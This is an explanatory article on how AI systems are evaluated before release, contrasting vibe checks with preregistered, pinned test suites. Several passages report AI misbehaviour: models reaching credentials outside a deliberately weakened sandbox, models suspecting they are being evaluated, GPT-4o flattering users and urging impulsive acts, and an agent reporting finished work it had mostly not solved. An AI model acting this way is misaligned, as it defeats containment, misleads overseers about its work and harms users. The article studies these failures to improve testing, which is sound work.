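# Informal and systematic evaluation of AI systems: repeating results, deciding releases and earning outside trust

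## What is tested before an AI system is released, and in what ways

Pre-release evaluation examines what an AI system can do, how it behaves and where it fails, so that somebody can decide whether to let other people use it. Most such systems are now built around a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a great deal of existing text. Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, and the same request can produce different answers on different occasions, so developers have to test the system because they cannot tell how it will behave by reading the code.

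Some of the testing is informal (or ad hoc), which means it has no fixed set of cases, scoring rule or pass mark, and the testers also judge the outcome. In systematic evaluation, someone writes down the cases, the conditions, the scoring and how the results will be used in decisions before seeing those results. Most testing of both kinds happens inside the company that made the system. Kumari reports this of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its systems or reviews its evidence.

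Testers seldom test a model by itself. They usually test it inside a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model carry out a task. The harness, model version, settings, safeguards against misuse, and budget of time and computing together make up the configuration being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of a single model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is directly available only to vetted users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in the next version of the pair, a different model answers cybersecurity requests that Fable blocks. A cybersecurity score for Mythos is therefore a poor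 guide to the cybersecurity help the public can get from Fable.

### From the end of training to release

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots, and can test any of them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company evaluates several snapshots, then bases its final judgement of catastrophic risk on the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it. The exact version being considered for release is called the candidate. The developer must therefore first decide which version to put forward, and from then on a result from an older snapshot is evidence about a related version rather than the candidate itself. Unless Anthropic notes otherwise, the results in the system card come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on.

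Promotion means moving a candidate to the next stage, and a promotion criterion is a condition the candidate must meet first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lays out three stages (research, internal deployment, external deployment) with a safety review before each advance. In the research stage, the model runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that limits what it can reach. At the end of this stage, OpenAI decides whether employees may use the model for practical work. This is a large step, though outsiders tend to overlook it because no customer is involved. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which reports on the same post, OpenAI's staff can give a model in internal use access to more of the internet and to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure. Anthropic also holds a separate review before internal deployment, described in a section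 of its *Risk Report* (2026).

The developer then decides whether anyone outside may use the candidate, and how many people. One cautious intermediate step is shadow deployment. Bureau of AI's glossary entry *Shadow Deployment* defines this as running the candidate beside the live system on the same real inputs, with its outputs logged and never shown to users. A limited trial goes further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an A/B test for ChatGPT updates, in which a small number of users get the candidate and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

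At general release, the developer must decide who gets the system and with which safeguards. The Fable and Mythos pair is one example of how to do this. After release, the developer can still decide to go back to the old version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update to its model GPT‑4o made it too eager to please. A developer can also hold back a candidate before release. OpenAI says it did this with GPT‑6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. A firm that buys a model and builds a product on it skips the training but still faces the later decisions.

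Many tests do not affect any of these decisions. A model that fails a blocking evaluation is not promoted, while the developer only tracks the results of other evaluations. In its account of 2025, OpenAI wrote that its blocking safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harms by a malicious user, and that it had used tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to follow overall progress. A long list of published tests does not by itself show which of them could have stopped the release.

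### Where the evidence comes from

The simplest source of evidence is a person trying the candidate model. At OpenAI, internal experts spend a lot of time with each new model before launch, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", to get a feel for whether its replies are helpful and respectful. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, consider such checks methodologically weak but grant that they often catch obvious failures early.

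A formal suite is a fixed, versioned collection of test tasks with a scoring method. Anthropic has one made up of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published, and a model's score is the share it rediscovers. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Trying the models by hand could not reliably measure a gap of that size.

In a simulation, the system acts over many steps in an imitation of the setting where people will use it. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by breaking out. Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox, which Mythos 5.2 did in 3.1% of scenarios and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39%. A simulation can have fixed scenarios and a fixed score, as this one appears to, so it is not sharply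 distinct from a formal suite. In practice, a simulation records the series of actions a system takes, while a typical suite marks an answer.

A signed report gives results that a named person vouches for or that are signed with a cryptographic key. The older model is the accountant's report. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites a comment that an accountant's report states the criteria, the level of assurance, the responsibilities of auditor and management, and any limitations. System cards, which developers publish with new models, do part of this job, although a company's name on the cover is a weaker guarantee than an auditor's signature. Attestation is also a signed statement, usually produced by hardware, of which software and data a run used.

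Signed reports are records of tests, though people often list them alongside test suites and simulations as another way of testing. A signature identifies who is to blame for a careless test, which has some value, but it doesn't make the test more careful.

In practice developers combine all of these. Anthropic's general process for assessing catastrophic risk uses automated evaluations, attempts by outside experts to provoke dangerous behaviour (red teaming), third-party assessments and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people at a task compared with what they could do without it. The company says that it may omit some of the more laborious methods, such as uplift trials, for a model that does not advance the frontier. The evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 includes test suites, a simulated covert influence operation and outside testing. The influence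 simulation used a variant with reduced safety training, and the tests of the model as an agent left out safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Such configurations are reasonable for finding out what a model could do at worst, but they are a poor basis for estimating how the product will behave in ordinary use.

Government bodies now favour the same mixture. *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests a "layered" approach in which automated tests serve as a baseline or a screen alongside periodic human review. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a framework for organisations that want to assemble their own assessment from a set of test events,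 according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### Repeatable, reproducible, valid

Suppose a kitchen scale always reads 50 grams too high. A cook puts 200 grams of flour on it five times and reads 250 each time. The result has repeatability, which means that the same team gets a consistent result when it runs the test again. A neighbour follows the cook's instructions on the same scale and also reads 250, so the result also has reproducibility, which means that another team gets a consistent result from the same materials and description. But the scale lacks validity, the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures. Weighing the flour again on the same scale will never reveal the error, so someone has to check the scale against another one or an object of known weight.

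The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional body for computer scientists, distinguishes between reproducing a result and replicating it. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when a different team obtains it using the original team's materials, and "replicated" when the different team uses materials it developed independently. Until that year ACM used the two words the other way round, as older computing papers do, so it helps to check which sense a writer means.

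Results can be consistent without being identical. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* calls for agreement within a tolerance acceptable for the type of experiment, close enough that the main claims stand. Language models need to be tested with such a tolerance because their outputs vary even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. The International Network warns evaluators that this variation arises partly from how a provider's computers batch requests together. A claim that a model's results are repeatable should include the number of runs and the spread among them.

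A scale that is always off by 50 grams can still show which of two bags is heavier, because the error cancels out. Developers rely on something similar in what El Filali and Bedar call non-regression testing, where the absolute score matters less than whether the new version has dropped below the old one. A constant error does matter when a promotion criterion sets a pass mark, just as it would when a recipe calls for exactly 250 grams. The error also cancels out only if it is the same for both versions, which nobody can take for granted with models. For example, a scoring method that favours long answers will overrate a new version that writes longer answers than its predecessor.

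Evaluators distinguish construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it claims to measure, from external validity, which is whether results under test conditions carry over to real use. An exam on refund policy might measure knowledge of the policy very well and still predict little about how the test-taker would treat an angry customer. Suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

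### How systematic is an evaluation?

An evaluation can be more or less systematic in at least five respects: fixed cases, fixed scoring, a recorded configuration, a decision rule set in advance, and a record that others can check. It can be strong in one respect and lack another entirely.

A team may download a well-known public benchmark, run it once without recording the settings, and announce the percentage. The test cases are formal, but everything else is ad hoc. Even the scoring is in doubt, because counting the best of several attempts gives a higher figure than taking the average. El Filali and Bedar point out that details as small as token spacing (a token is the word fragment a model reads), or the marker that opens a text in Google's Gemma models, can change performance by a large amount. Different providers can also serve versions of nominally the same model that differ materially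 in capability. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to record the provider, model version, code version, prompt templates and scoring set-up. Without these, a second team that gets a different number cannot tell whether the cause is an error or a difference in conditions.

The table places four typical evaluations along the five lines.

| Evaluation | Fixed cases | Fixed scoring | Recorded configuration | Decision rule in advance | Record others can check |
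|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert chats with the candidate for an afternoon | No | No | Sometimes | No | Rarely |
| A public benchmark, run once with unrecorded settings | Yes | In part | No | No | No |
| An in-house safety suite that the developer only tracks | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Inside the company |
| Experts attack the candidate freely, under a written rule that any serious breach stops the release | No | In part | Yes | Yes | If they keep transcripts |

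The free attack in the bottom row constrains the release decision more than the tracked suite does, though most people would consider it the informal one. The International Network counts preregistration as best practice. Evaluators document, review and approve their experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model to be tested, which comes close to settling all five lines together. Few evaluations go this far yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

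Making an evaluation more systematic does not always improve it. Automated grading, for example, can make results more repeatable but less valid. The International Network cautions that automating the grading pulls evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, which may not be what they wanted to know.

### The refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds of up to 100 dollars without an employee's approval. The shop's engineers have prepared an update that uses a newer model from an outside supplier and has rewritten instructions on damaged goods. The manager must decide within two weeks whether to release it.

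The candidate here is that model version with those instructions, the order-lookup and refund tools, the 100-dollar cap and a limit on the number of steps per conversation. The supplier's published system card covers only part of what the manager has to decide about, because the model's testers never saw the shop's instructions or its refund tool. To fill the gap, support staff can spend an afternoon playing difficult customers. The engineers can turn past requests into a test suite, each with the correct outcome attached, or build a simulation with an artificial customer and a dummy payment system. The head of support can sign a report of the findings. If the results are good, the update might run in shadow for a few days and then serve a small share of customers before it serves everyone.

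The shop also has to choose what to test for. NTIA distinguishes checking a developer's own claim from checking a system against criteria independent of the developer's claims. "The agent never pays the same refund twice" is a claim, and testing it tends to give a yes or no answer. Testing whether the agent turns down customers who write poor English more often than others involves outside criteria, and the shop does not get to decide alone what counts as unfair treatment.

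Three questions apply at every step of those two weeks, and again when outsiders look at the result. Could another party get the same result using the shop's materials and description? Who sets the release criteria, and do they set them before seeing the scores? Why should a customer or the payment company trust tests they did not run?

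## Testing by hand: what informal evaluation finds and what it cannot show

The shop's cheapest test is to have support staff play difficult customers for an afternoon. Many larger organisations start the same way. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve described beginning with a vibe check, but only three could explain at all clearly what they do in one. A second team can't repeat a test if the first team can't describe how it was done.

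Informal testing takes several overlapping forms. In a spot check, someone reads a handful of outputs to look for obvious problems. In a vibe check, which is longer and looser, the tester keeps using the system until they form an overall impression. In open-ended red teaming, the tester chooses each new attack after seeing how the last one went.

### Who tests, and what they ask

At OpenAI the testers are experienced model designers who know the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Elsewhere they may be the system's developers, or specialists such as lawyers who check legal answers. Different testers notice different things. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed someone who worked on a voice interface for cars and recalled sessions in which the engineers thought the system's odd response was a bug, but the user was delighted with it. Another team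 gave its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising in a way nobody on the team had noticed.

Testers mostly choose prompts from their own lives. For *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, and 82% had tested models in this way. They most often tried tasks from their own work and compared two models' answers side by side. Some also made vague requests on purpose, ran the same prompt several times, or kept a few favourite prompts to try on every new model. In judging answers, 92% said they looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for fit with the way they work.

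The main advantage of a person over a fixed test suite is that a person can follow up on a suspicious answer. Suppose a member of the shop's support staff asks the agent for a refund on a broken mug, and it replies that it has refunded "this parcel". The order came in two parcels, so the wording makes her suspicious. She asks again in a new conversation, mentioning the other parcel, and the agent pays a second time. She then changes one detail at a time (a single parcel, a missing mug instead of a broken one) until she knows when the double payment happens. A fixed suite would have tested this case only if somebody had already thought of it.

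A tester also has to run the same request several times, because the answers can differ. One interviewee described a system that worked "two times in five". If a failure instead occurs in two runs out of five, a tester will miss it 60% of the time with one try and about 8% of the time with five.

How the impressions add up to a judgement is harder to describe. Several interviewees called it a gut feeling. A designer of a creative-writing assistant was more orderly, running the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters, asking herself whether each reply sounded like a real person, and entering a mark out of ten in a very large spreadsheet. She still said that it came down to vibes, and she was right, because she had a fixed set of cases but no rule that would have led someone else to the same marks.

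Two careful testers can prefer different models without either making a mistake. Itzhak and colleagues described four imaginary programmers, including a beginner, and had a language model rewrite benchmark problems as each of them might ask. Other language models then judged which of two answers suited that person better. For the beginner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in only 3% of comparisons on the original wording, but in 77% on the beginner's wording. Neutral paraphrases barely changed the win rate, which suggests that the added context made the difference rather than the rewording. The size of the effect is less certain because human and machine judges agreed poorly on a small sample of the rewritten prompts. Some of the shift may come from biases in the judging models.

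Red teaming shows the same split. It began in military war games, where one team played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, and found that professional background shaped whether they saw the work as exploration or as classification. A team that runs a stored collection of hostile prompts, such as the 500 in the AdvBench dataset of 2023, and counts the successes is using a formal suite, whatever it calls the exercise. The team will learn how the candidate handles those prompts, but very little about how it would handle attacks that nobody has written yet.

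### How far testers agree

Whether two people reach the same verdict on a transcript seems to depend heavily on what they are judging and how the question is asked.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), raters reviewed 500 attacks on each of two models and judged how successful each attack had been. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 means perfect agreement and 0 about what chance would produce), was only 0.49 even after the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. The paper calls this "poor to fair". *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports much better agreement on how harmful outputs were, 0.799 on a comparable measure, Krippendorff's alpha, but agreement varied by model, from 0.818 for GPT‑4o to 0.534 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5.

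In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight model releases, raters differed mostly over whether an output was "not at all" or only "mildly" harmful, and almost never gave ratings at opposite ends of the scale. Informal testers will probably agree that an answer is appalling, but they are much less likely to agree on whether a refund agent is slightly curt or a chatbot is slightly sycophantic.

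Wording can also sway people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes differently worded prompts whose harm ratings differed by as much as 100 points although their dangerous content was identical. It also notes that raters without technical knowledge may have no real opinion about, say, a software exploit, but will rate it anyway.

An automated evaluator may judge the same response consistently, but its verdict still depends on how someone chose to define a successful attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and ran automated evaluators from them on identical outputs. The evaluators could disagree about the same response, sometimes enough to change which model looked safer. Some counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success for the attacker, while others required an answer that could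 plausibly cause harm.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of informal testers noticing a problem that the measurements did not show is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI called the updated model sycophantic because it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI traced the change to training. In one stage, the company scores the model's responses with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce more of whatever scores well. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal weakened the one that had been limiting flattery. The company had tried the new signal and several other changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement.

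The candidate then went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What OpenAI looked at | What it saw in the April candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed datasets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Spot checks and expert testing | How the model came across to experienced designers who used it | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
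| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch, and no test for sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's managers launched an update that had good scores and happy users, even though a few experts had a bad feeling about it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's message. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

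*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The winner, known internally as HH, was the version users preferred and came back to daily. The Model Behavior team, which ran the vibe check, found that HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users too lavishly. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

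That seems to conflict with OpenAI's own account, in which nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and some testers worried more about tone and style. The accounts could both be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves but whatever summary the decision-makers read did not mention sycophancy. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI has not published the testers' notes.

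The rollback also did not fully fix the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was one of the updates that chief executive Sam Altman called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the testers were comparing HH with its predecessor, their baseline was a model that already flattered people. Many users did like the warmth. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT‑4o on 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among its remaining devoted users, perhaps 100,000 a day. So the A/B test may have correctly measured what users liked, but it was a mistake to treat that as evidence that the model was good for them.

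People using the system noticed a fault that no test in the release process measured. OpenAI itself concluded that the expert testers had picked up on a blind spot in its metrics. A test could have caught the same fault, though, so the case does not show that a tester's feel for a model is irreplaceable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI has not said how often its experts think a candidate feels off and the release then goes well. Without that number, nobody can work out how much weight to give their doubts.

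OpenAI also had no agreed rule for what should happen when the expert testers objected but the scores were good, so its managers had to settle the question while a popular update was waiting to be released. Bad scores might not have led to action either. Of van der Maden and colleagues' 19 interviewees, 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into action. One of them tracked "groundedness", which is whether an answer is based on the documents the system was given. When she asked whether the company would pull the product over bad scores, no one answered.

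OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would block a launch because of qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It would also give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec, and sometimes let volunteers try a candidate early. It promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. The changes are sensible, but OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, to stop a launch. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published three months after the rollback, noted that the company had not arranged any independent check of its fixes. It also listed as open questions who had approved the update and what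 threshold it had to meet.

### What forty trials can show

Even a perfectly attentive tester can miss a rare failure by trying too few requests. Suppose that the shop's updated agent handles 1% of requests wrongly, and that the staff spend their afternoon testing it on 40 requests picked at random from last month's. The chance that all 40 go well is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so the staff have only about a 33% chance of seeing at least one failure. In general, if a share *p* of requests goes wrong, the chance of at least one failure in *n* random trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

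The staff therefore find no failures on two out of three such afternoons. If the shop receives 2,000 requests a week, the agent meanwhile makes about 20 mistakes a week. The staff would need 299 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

An afternoon of testing without errors doesn't rule out a much worse agent either. An agent that fails on 5% of requests would still get through 40 random trials without an error about 13% of the time. A confidence interval is the usual way to state which failure rates a result leaves open. The calculation also assumes that the staff recognise every failure. If they overlook half, perhaps because the agent's reply is polite and the error is visible only in the payment record, their chance of catching a problem that affects 1% of requests falls from 33% to about 18%.

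Skilled testers do better because they choose cases they suspect will fail. Suppose all the failures come from orders sent in two parcels, which make up 2% of requests, and the agent gets half of those wrong. The overall failure rate is still 1%. An employee who remembers that split orders confused the old system and tries five of them has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with about 33% for someone who tries 40 random requests.

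But she can't then tell the manager how often the agent fails, because the number of failures she finds depends on which situations she tests and for how long. If she spends the whole afternoon on split orders, she might record 20 failures in 40 trials, and it would be badly wrong to conclude that the agent fails on half of customers' requests. She could estimate the overall rate if she knew that split orders were 2% of requests and had also tested a random sample of the rest. In most exploratory sessions, nobody knows how common the tester's chosen situations are.

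When a tester finds nothing, the agent may be sound, or she may have tested split orders when the problem was with gift cards. An informal session can't show that failures are rare, but it can show that a failure exists, which is often reason enough to delay a release.

### Keeping what the testers find

The shop can preserve most of the value of that afternoon with a short written record. First, someone writes down the aim in a sentence or two, such as "find ways to get paid twice, or to get paid for something we don't cover". The testers still choose their own prompts, and a later reader can see what the session did not look for. That would have been useful to know about the team of experts, who were focused on tone.

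The software should save every conversation in full, including the agent's calls to the refund tool, together with the configuration and the order data behind each case. Without these records, a double refund seen on Tuesday is hard to verify by Friday, especially if the supplier has changed the model in between. Such record-keeping seems rare. Only six of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees described documenting their evaluation methods for later use, though one team that kept such material reported that it saved weeks of work.

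Each tester should then write down what they found, and whether they would release the update, before anyone discusses it. If three testers separately write that the agent seems too generous, the manager has three observations, but may have only one if they say so after hearing it from the head of support. Separate notes also preserve a lone objection that group discussion tends to suppress, and they show the manager how far the testers agree.

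The step that matters most comes afterwards, when an engineer turns each confirmed finding into a permanent test case. For the double refund, the case would contain:

- the starting state, which is one order in two parcels with one broken mug worth 18 dollars
- the customer's messages, taken from the transcript
- the correct outcome, which is a single refund of 18 dollars, checked in the dummy payment system and not in the agent's reply
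- the number of runs, since the failure does not appear every time

A few variants with other items and wording would keep the engineers from passing the test by patching one phrase. The test also needs a case in which two mugs really are broken and the second refund is correct, because otherwise an agent that refuses any second refund request would pass. From then on the engineers run these cases on every update, so the shop no longer depends on one employee remembering that split orders cause trouble.

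Vaguer impressions take more work to turn into criteria. One interviewee, who works on an educational platform, lists what he likes and dislikes in the outputs and tries to identify the reason for each reaction, which he then uses as a criterion. The experts' impression that HH "felt off" could have been turned into a criterion in the same way. The Model Spec, as Georgetown Law quotes it, already included the principle that the factual content of an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question. A tester could have shown the model the same weak business plan many times, sometimes as the user's own idea and sometimes as a stranger's, and counted how often the model rated it higher when it was the user's. That count would not have captured everything the experts disliked about HH, but it would have given them a figure to consider alongside the A/B results.

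A common objection is that all this structure discourages exploration. Testers with a form to fill in may look only for what the form mentions, and people who know that others will read their transcripts may try fewer strange or embarrassing things. Van der Maden and colleagues take this concern seriously, arguing that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems and that researchers should support them rather than replace them. They consider it an open question how to make such checks more systematic without losing what they detect.

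Some evidence suggests that noticing patterns in a model's answers is hard to automate. *VibeCheck* (2024) describes a system that uses a language model to look for differences in character between two sets of answers. The researchers compared its findings with those of 200 people who had read answers written by humans and by GPT‑3.5. The system found most of the same differences, but missed that GPT makes up facts. The researchers suspect that the GPT model used in the system had the same weakness.

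So the objection is a good reason not to direct testers during the session. Under the steps above, testers still choose what to type next and when to abandon a line of attack. The aim is set beforehand, the software records the session, and the notes and test cases are written afterwards. Permanent test cases can also free testers to explore, because nobody has to spend the afternoon rechecking last month's double refund. If the staff still feel constrained, the manager can give them a last hour with no aim, as long as the software keeps recording.

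## Building a test suite whose results others can obtain

The cases the staff saved from their afternoon of testing are the start of a formal suite. Suppose the shop expands the suite to 500 cases, runs the updated agent once on each and reports that the agent passes 82%. The payment company then runs the same 500 cases and gets 74%. If the shop recorded only the cases and the percentage, nobody can tell why the results differ.

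### Stating the claim

The shop should first write down the claim it wants the result to support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a system can do at its best, claims that one system outperforms another, and claims that safeguards withstand attack. To find out what a system can do at its best, evaluators should give it the strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably have. A comparison requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for both systems. To test safeguards, evaluators should mount the strongest credible attack.

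The shop wants to test whether, on refund requests like last quarter's, the updated agent reaches the correct outcome at least as often as the current one, with the same tools and step limit. The test cases must therefore resemble last quarter's refund requests, both agents must run on them, and politeness is not part of this comparison.

In an informal test, people usually try the system first and decide afterwards what the outcome shows, so a second team may get the same percentage and still disagree about what it means. Carro, Burnell and colleagues build the protocol in *PREP-Eval* around preregistration and ask evaluators to document and justify each later departure from the plan. They borrow the idea from fields such as medicine and psychology, where it tends to reduce false positives, and argue that AI developers have the same incentive as drug companies to report flattering results.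 If one team tries four scoring rules and reports the highest score, another team that chose its rule in advance will usually get a lower one.

A single dated page is enough for a shop. The engineers may change the plan as long as they record on the page what they changed and why.

### Choosing and versioning the tasks

The shop draws its 500 cases at random from last quarter's requests so that they match its claim. Each case includes the initial order data, the customer's messages and the correct outcome. The shop puts the double refund and the other cases its staff found in a separate set, because they are not a random sample.

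The engineers need a different set of past requests to try out new instructions. The International Network calls failing to keep such sets apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting the best out of a model. For a benchmark of limited size, it suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. A shop with thousands of old requests can reserve its 500 and not look at them until the end. If the engineers instead rewrite the instructions until those 500 pass, the payment company will probably get a lower score when it draws fresh requests from the same quarter.

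The suite also needs a version number, because correcting the expected outcome in 12 of the 500 refund requests can move the score by up to 2.4 points even though the agent is the same. In the scheme the network describes, the first part of the number changes when evaluators redesign the test, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug.

Well-known benchmarks are also often hard to rerun. A review cited by Carro and colleagues found that 17 of 24 benchmarks came without easy-to-run scripts for replicating the original paper's results. Anyone repeating those results has to rebuild part of the test from a description, and may make different choices from the original team.

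### Pinning the configuration

Pinning a configuration means fixing every part of it to an exact version, so nothing can change unnoticed between runs. The shop's record might look like this.

| Part | What the shop records | What can happen to a second team without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, dated version name, any known details of how the supplier runs it | It gets a different score from what looks like the same model |
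| Sampling settings | Temperature and all other settings, including those left at their defaults | Its software has other defaults, and the scores differ for no visible reason |
| Instructions | The full text, and the format that separates instructions from customer messages | The model handles an unfamiliar format badly and seems less capable |
| Tools and code | The commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the code | The refund tool returns errors that the first team never saw |
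| Starting data | A fresh copy of the orders and the dummy payment system for each case | Results depend on which case ran before |
| Budget | Maximum steps, tokens, retries and minutes | The agent stops earlier, or succeeds on a retry that the first team did not allow |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on | The agent refuses requests that it handled in the first run |

Some of these faults produce no error message. El Filali and Bedar describe servers that drop the end of a prompt when it exceeds the model's limit, so the model fails a question it never received. They also warn that leftovers from earlier trials can raise or lower a score. In the shop's suite, for example, an earlier case might already have refunded the broken mug. The dummy payment system would then reject the second refund, and the agent would pass a test it should have failed.

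The shop cannot hold everything constant, because the model runs on the supplier's computers. The International Network warns that a change of settings, a software bug or a switch to less precise numbers may degrade the model a provider serves, and that overall scores may not reveal this. It proposes checking that results on a small set of items roughly match published scores. The shop's own cases have no published scores, but the shop can set aside 50 of them and run those before and after each evaluation.

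Even then, results will differ somewhat when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to measure how much difference chance alone produces. The shop can do the same by running the 50 cases twice on the same day. With so few cases, it will notice only a large change at the supplier.

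Small details of a prompt other than token spacing also matter. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which changes to punctuation, capital letters or the order of examples shifted performance substantially. An informal tester who reports having "asked the agent to follow the refund policy" has not given others enough information to repeat the test.

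### Harness and budget

The harness can determine whether a model completes a long task. OpenAI reports that GPT‑5.5 did better on cyber ranges (practice networks for simulated attacks) when the harness used compaction, which preserves important context during a long run. A team whose harness lacks compaction would get a lower score from the same model and might underestimate how dangerous the model is.

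The token budget can have an even larger effect. OpenAI cites a result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute raised the budget in its cyber-range evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A report that gives a success rate without the budget therefore omits a factor that could matter more than the difference between two models. OpenAI recommends describing a score as performance under the harness and budget used, and calling it a lower bound if a larger budget would still have improved it.

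To compare results, evaluators have to hold both constant. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by the time a person would need. When METR enlarged its task suite and moved to different evaluation software, it announced the change and retested models under the new set-up. The shop should likewise retest its old agent whenever it changes the harness, because last year's score was measured with a different one.

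OpenAI also suggests its open-source coding harness, Codex CLI, as a shared basis for comparing coding agents. A fixed harness makes results easier to repeat. But a company's harness may suit its own models better than its rivals', so a careful evaluator would also run the comparison in a second harness.

The shop has a simpler choice because its claim is about the product. If customers get an agent that stops after 20 steps, the agent in the test should too.

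### Fixing the scoring

Informal testers often disagree about the same answer, so two teams can report different scores for identical behaviour. The shop needs a written scoring rule for each case. Where possible, the rule should require a check of the payment system, as it does for the double refund.

An agent's signal that it has finished is weak evidence of success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every attempt, but an independent check found that it had solved only 44%.

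El Filali and Bedar prefer pass/fail marks to a scale from one to five, because people disagree about what separates a three from a four. They also warn that all-or-nothing marking hides progress on long tasks. The shop can meet both concerns by using several pass/fail checks for each case: the right order, the right amount and no second payment. A case passes only if every check passes, and the engineers can still see which ones failed.

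Some qualities, such as whether the agent explains a refusal clearly, can't be checked against a database. If the shop uses another language model to grade them, that model and its instructions become part of the configuration, and the staff should compare its grades with their own on a sample. Even with these precautions, a broken test case or an agent that finds a shortcut can produce the same wrong score every time.

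### Why identical runs differ

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but the answers still vary.

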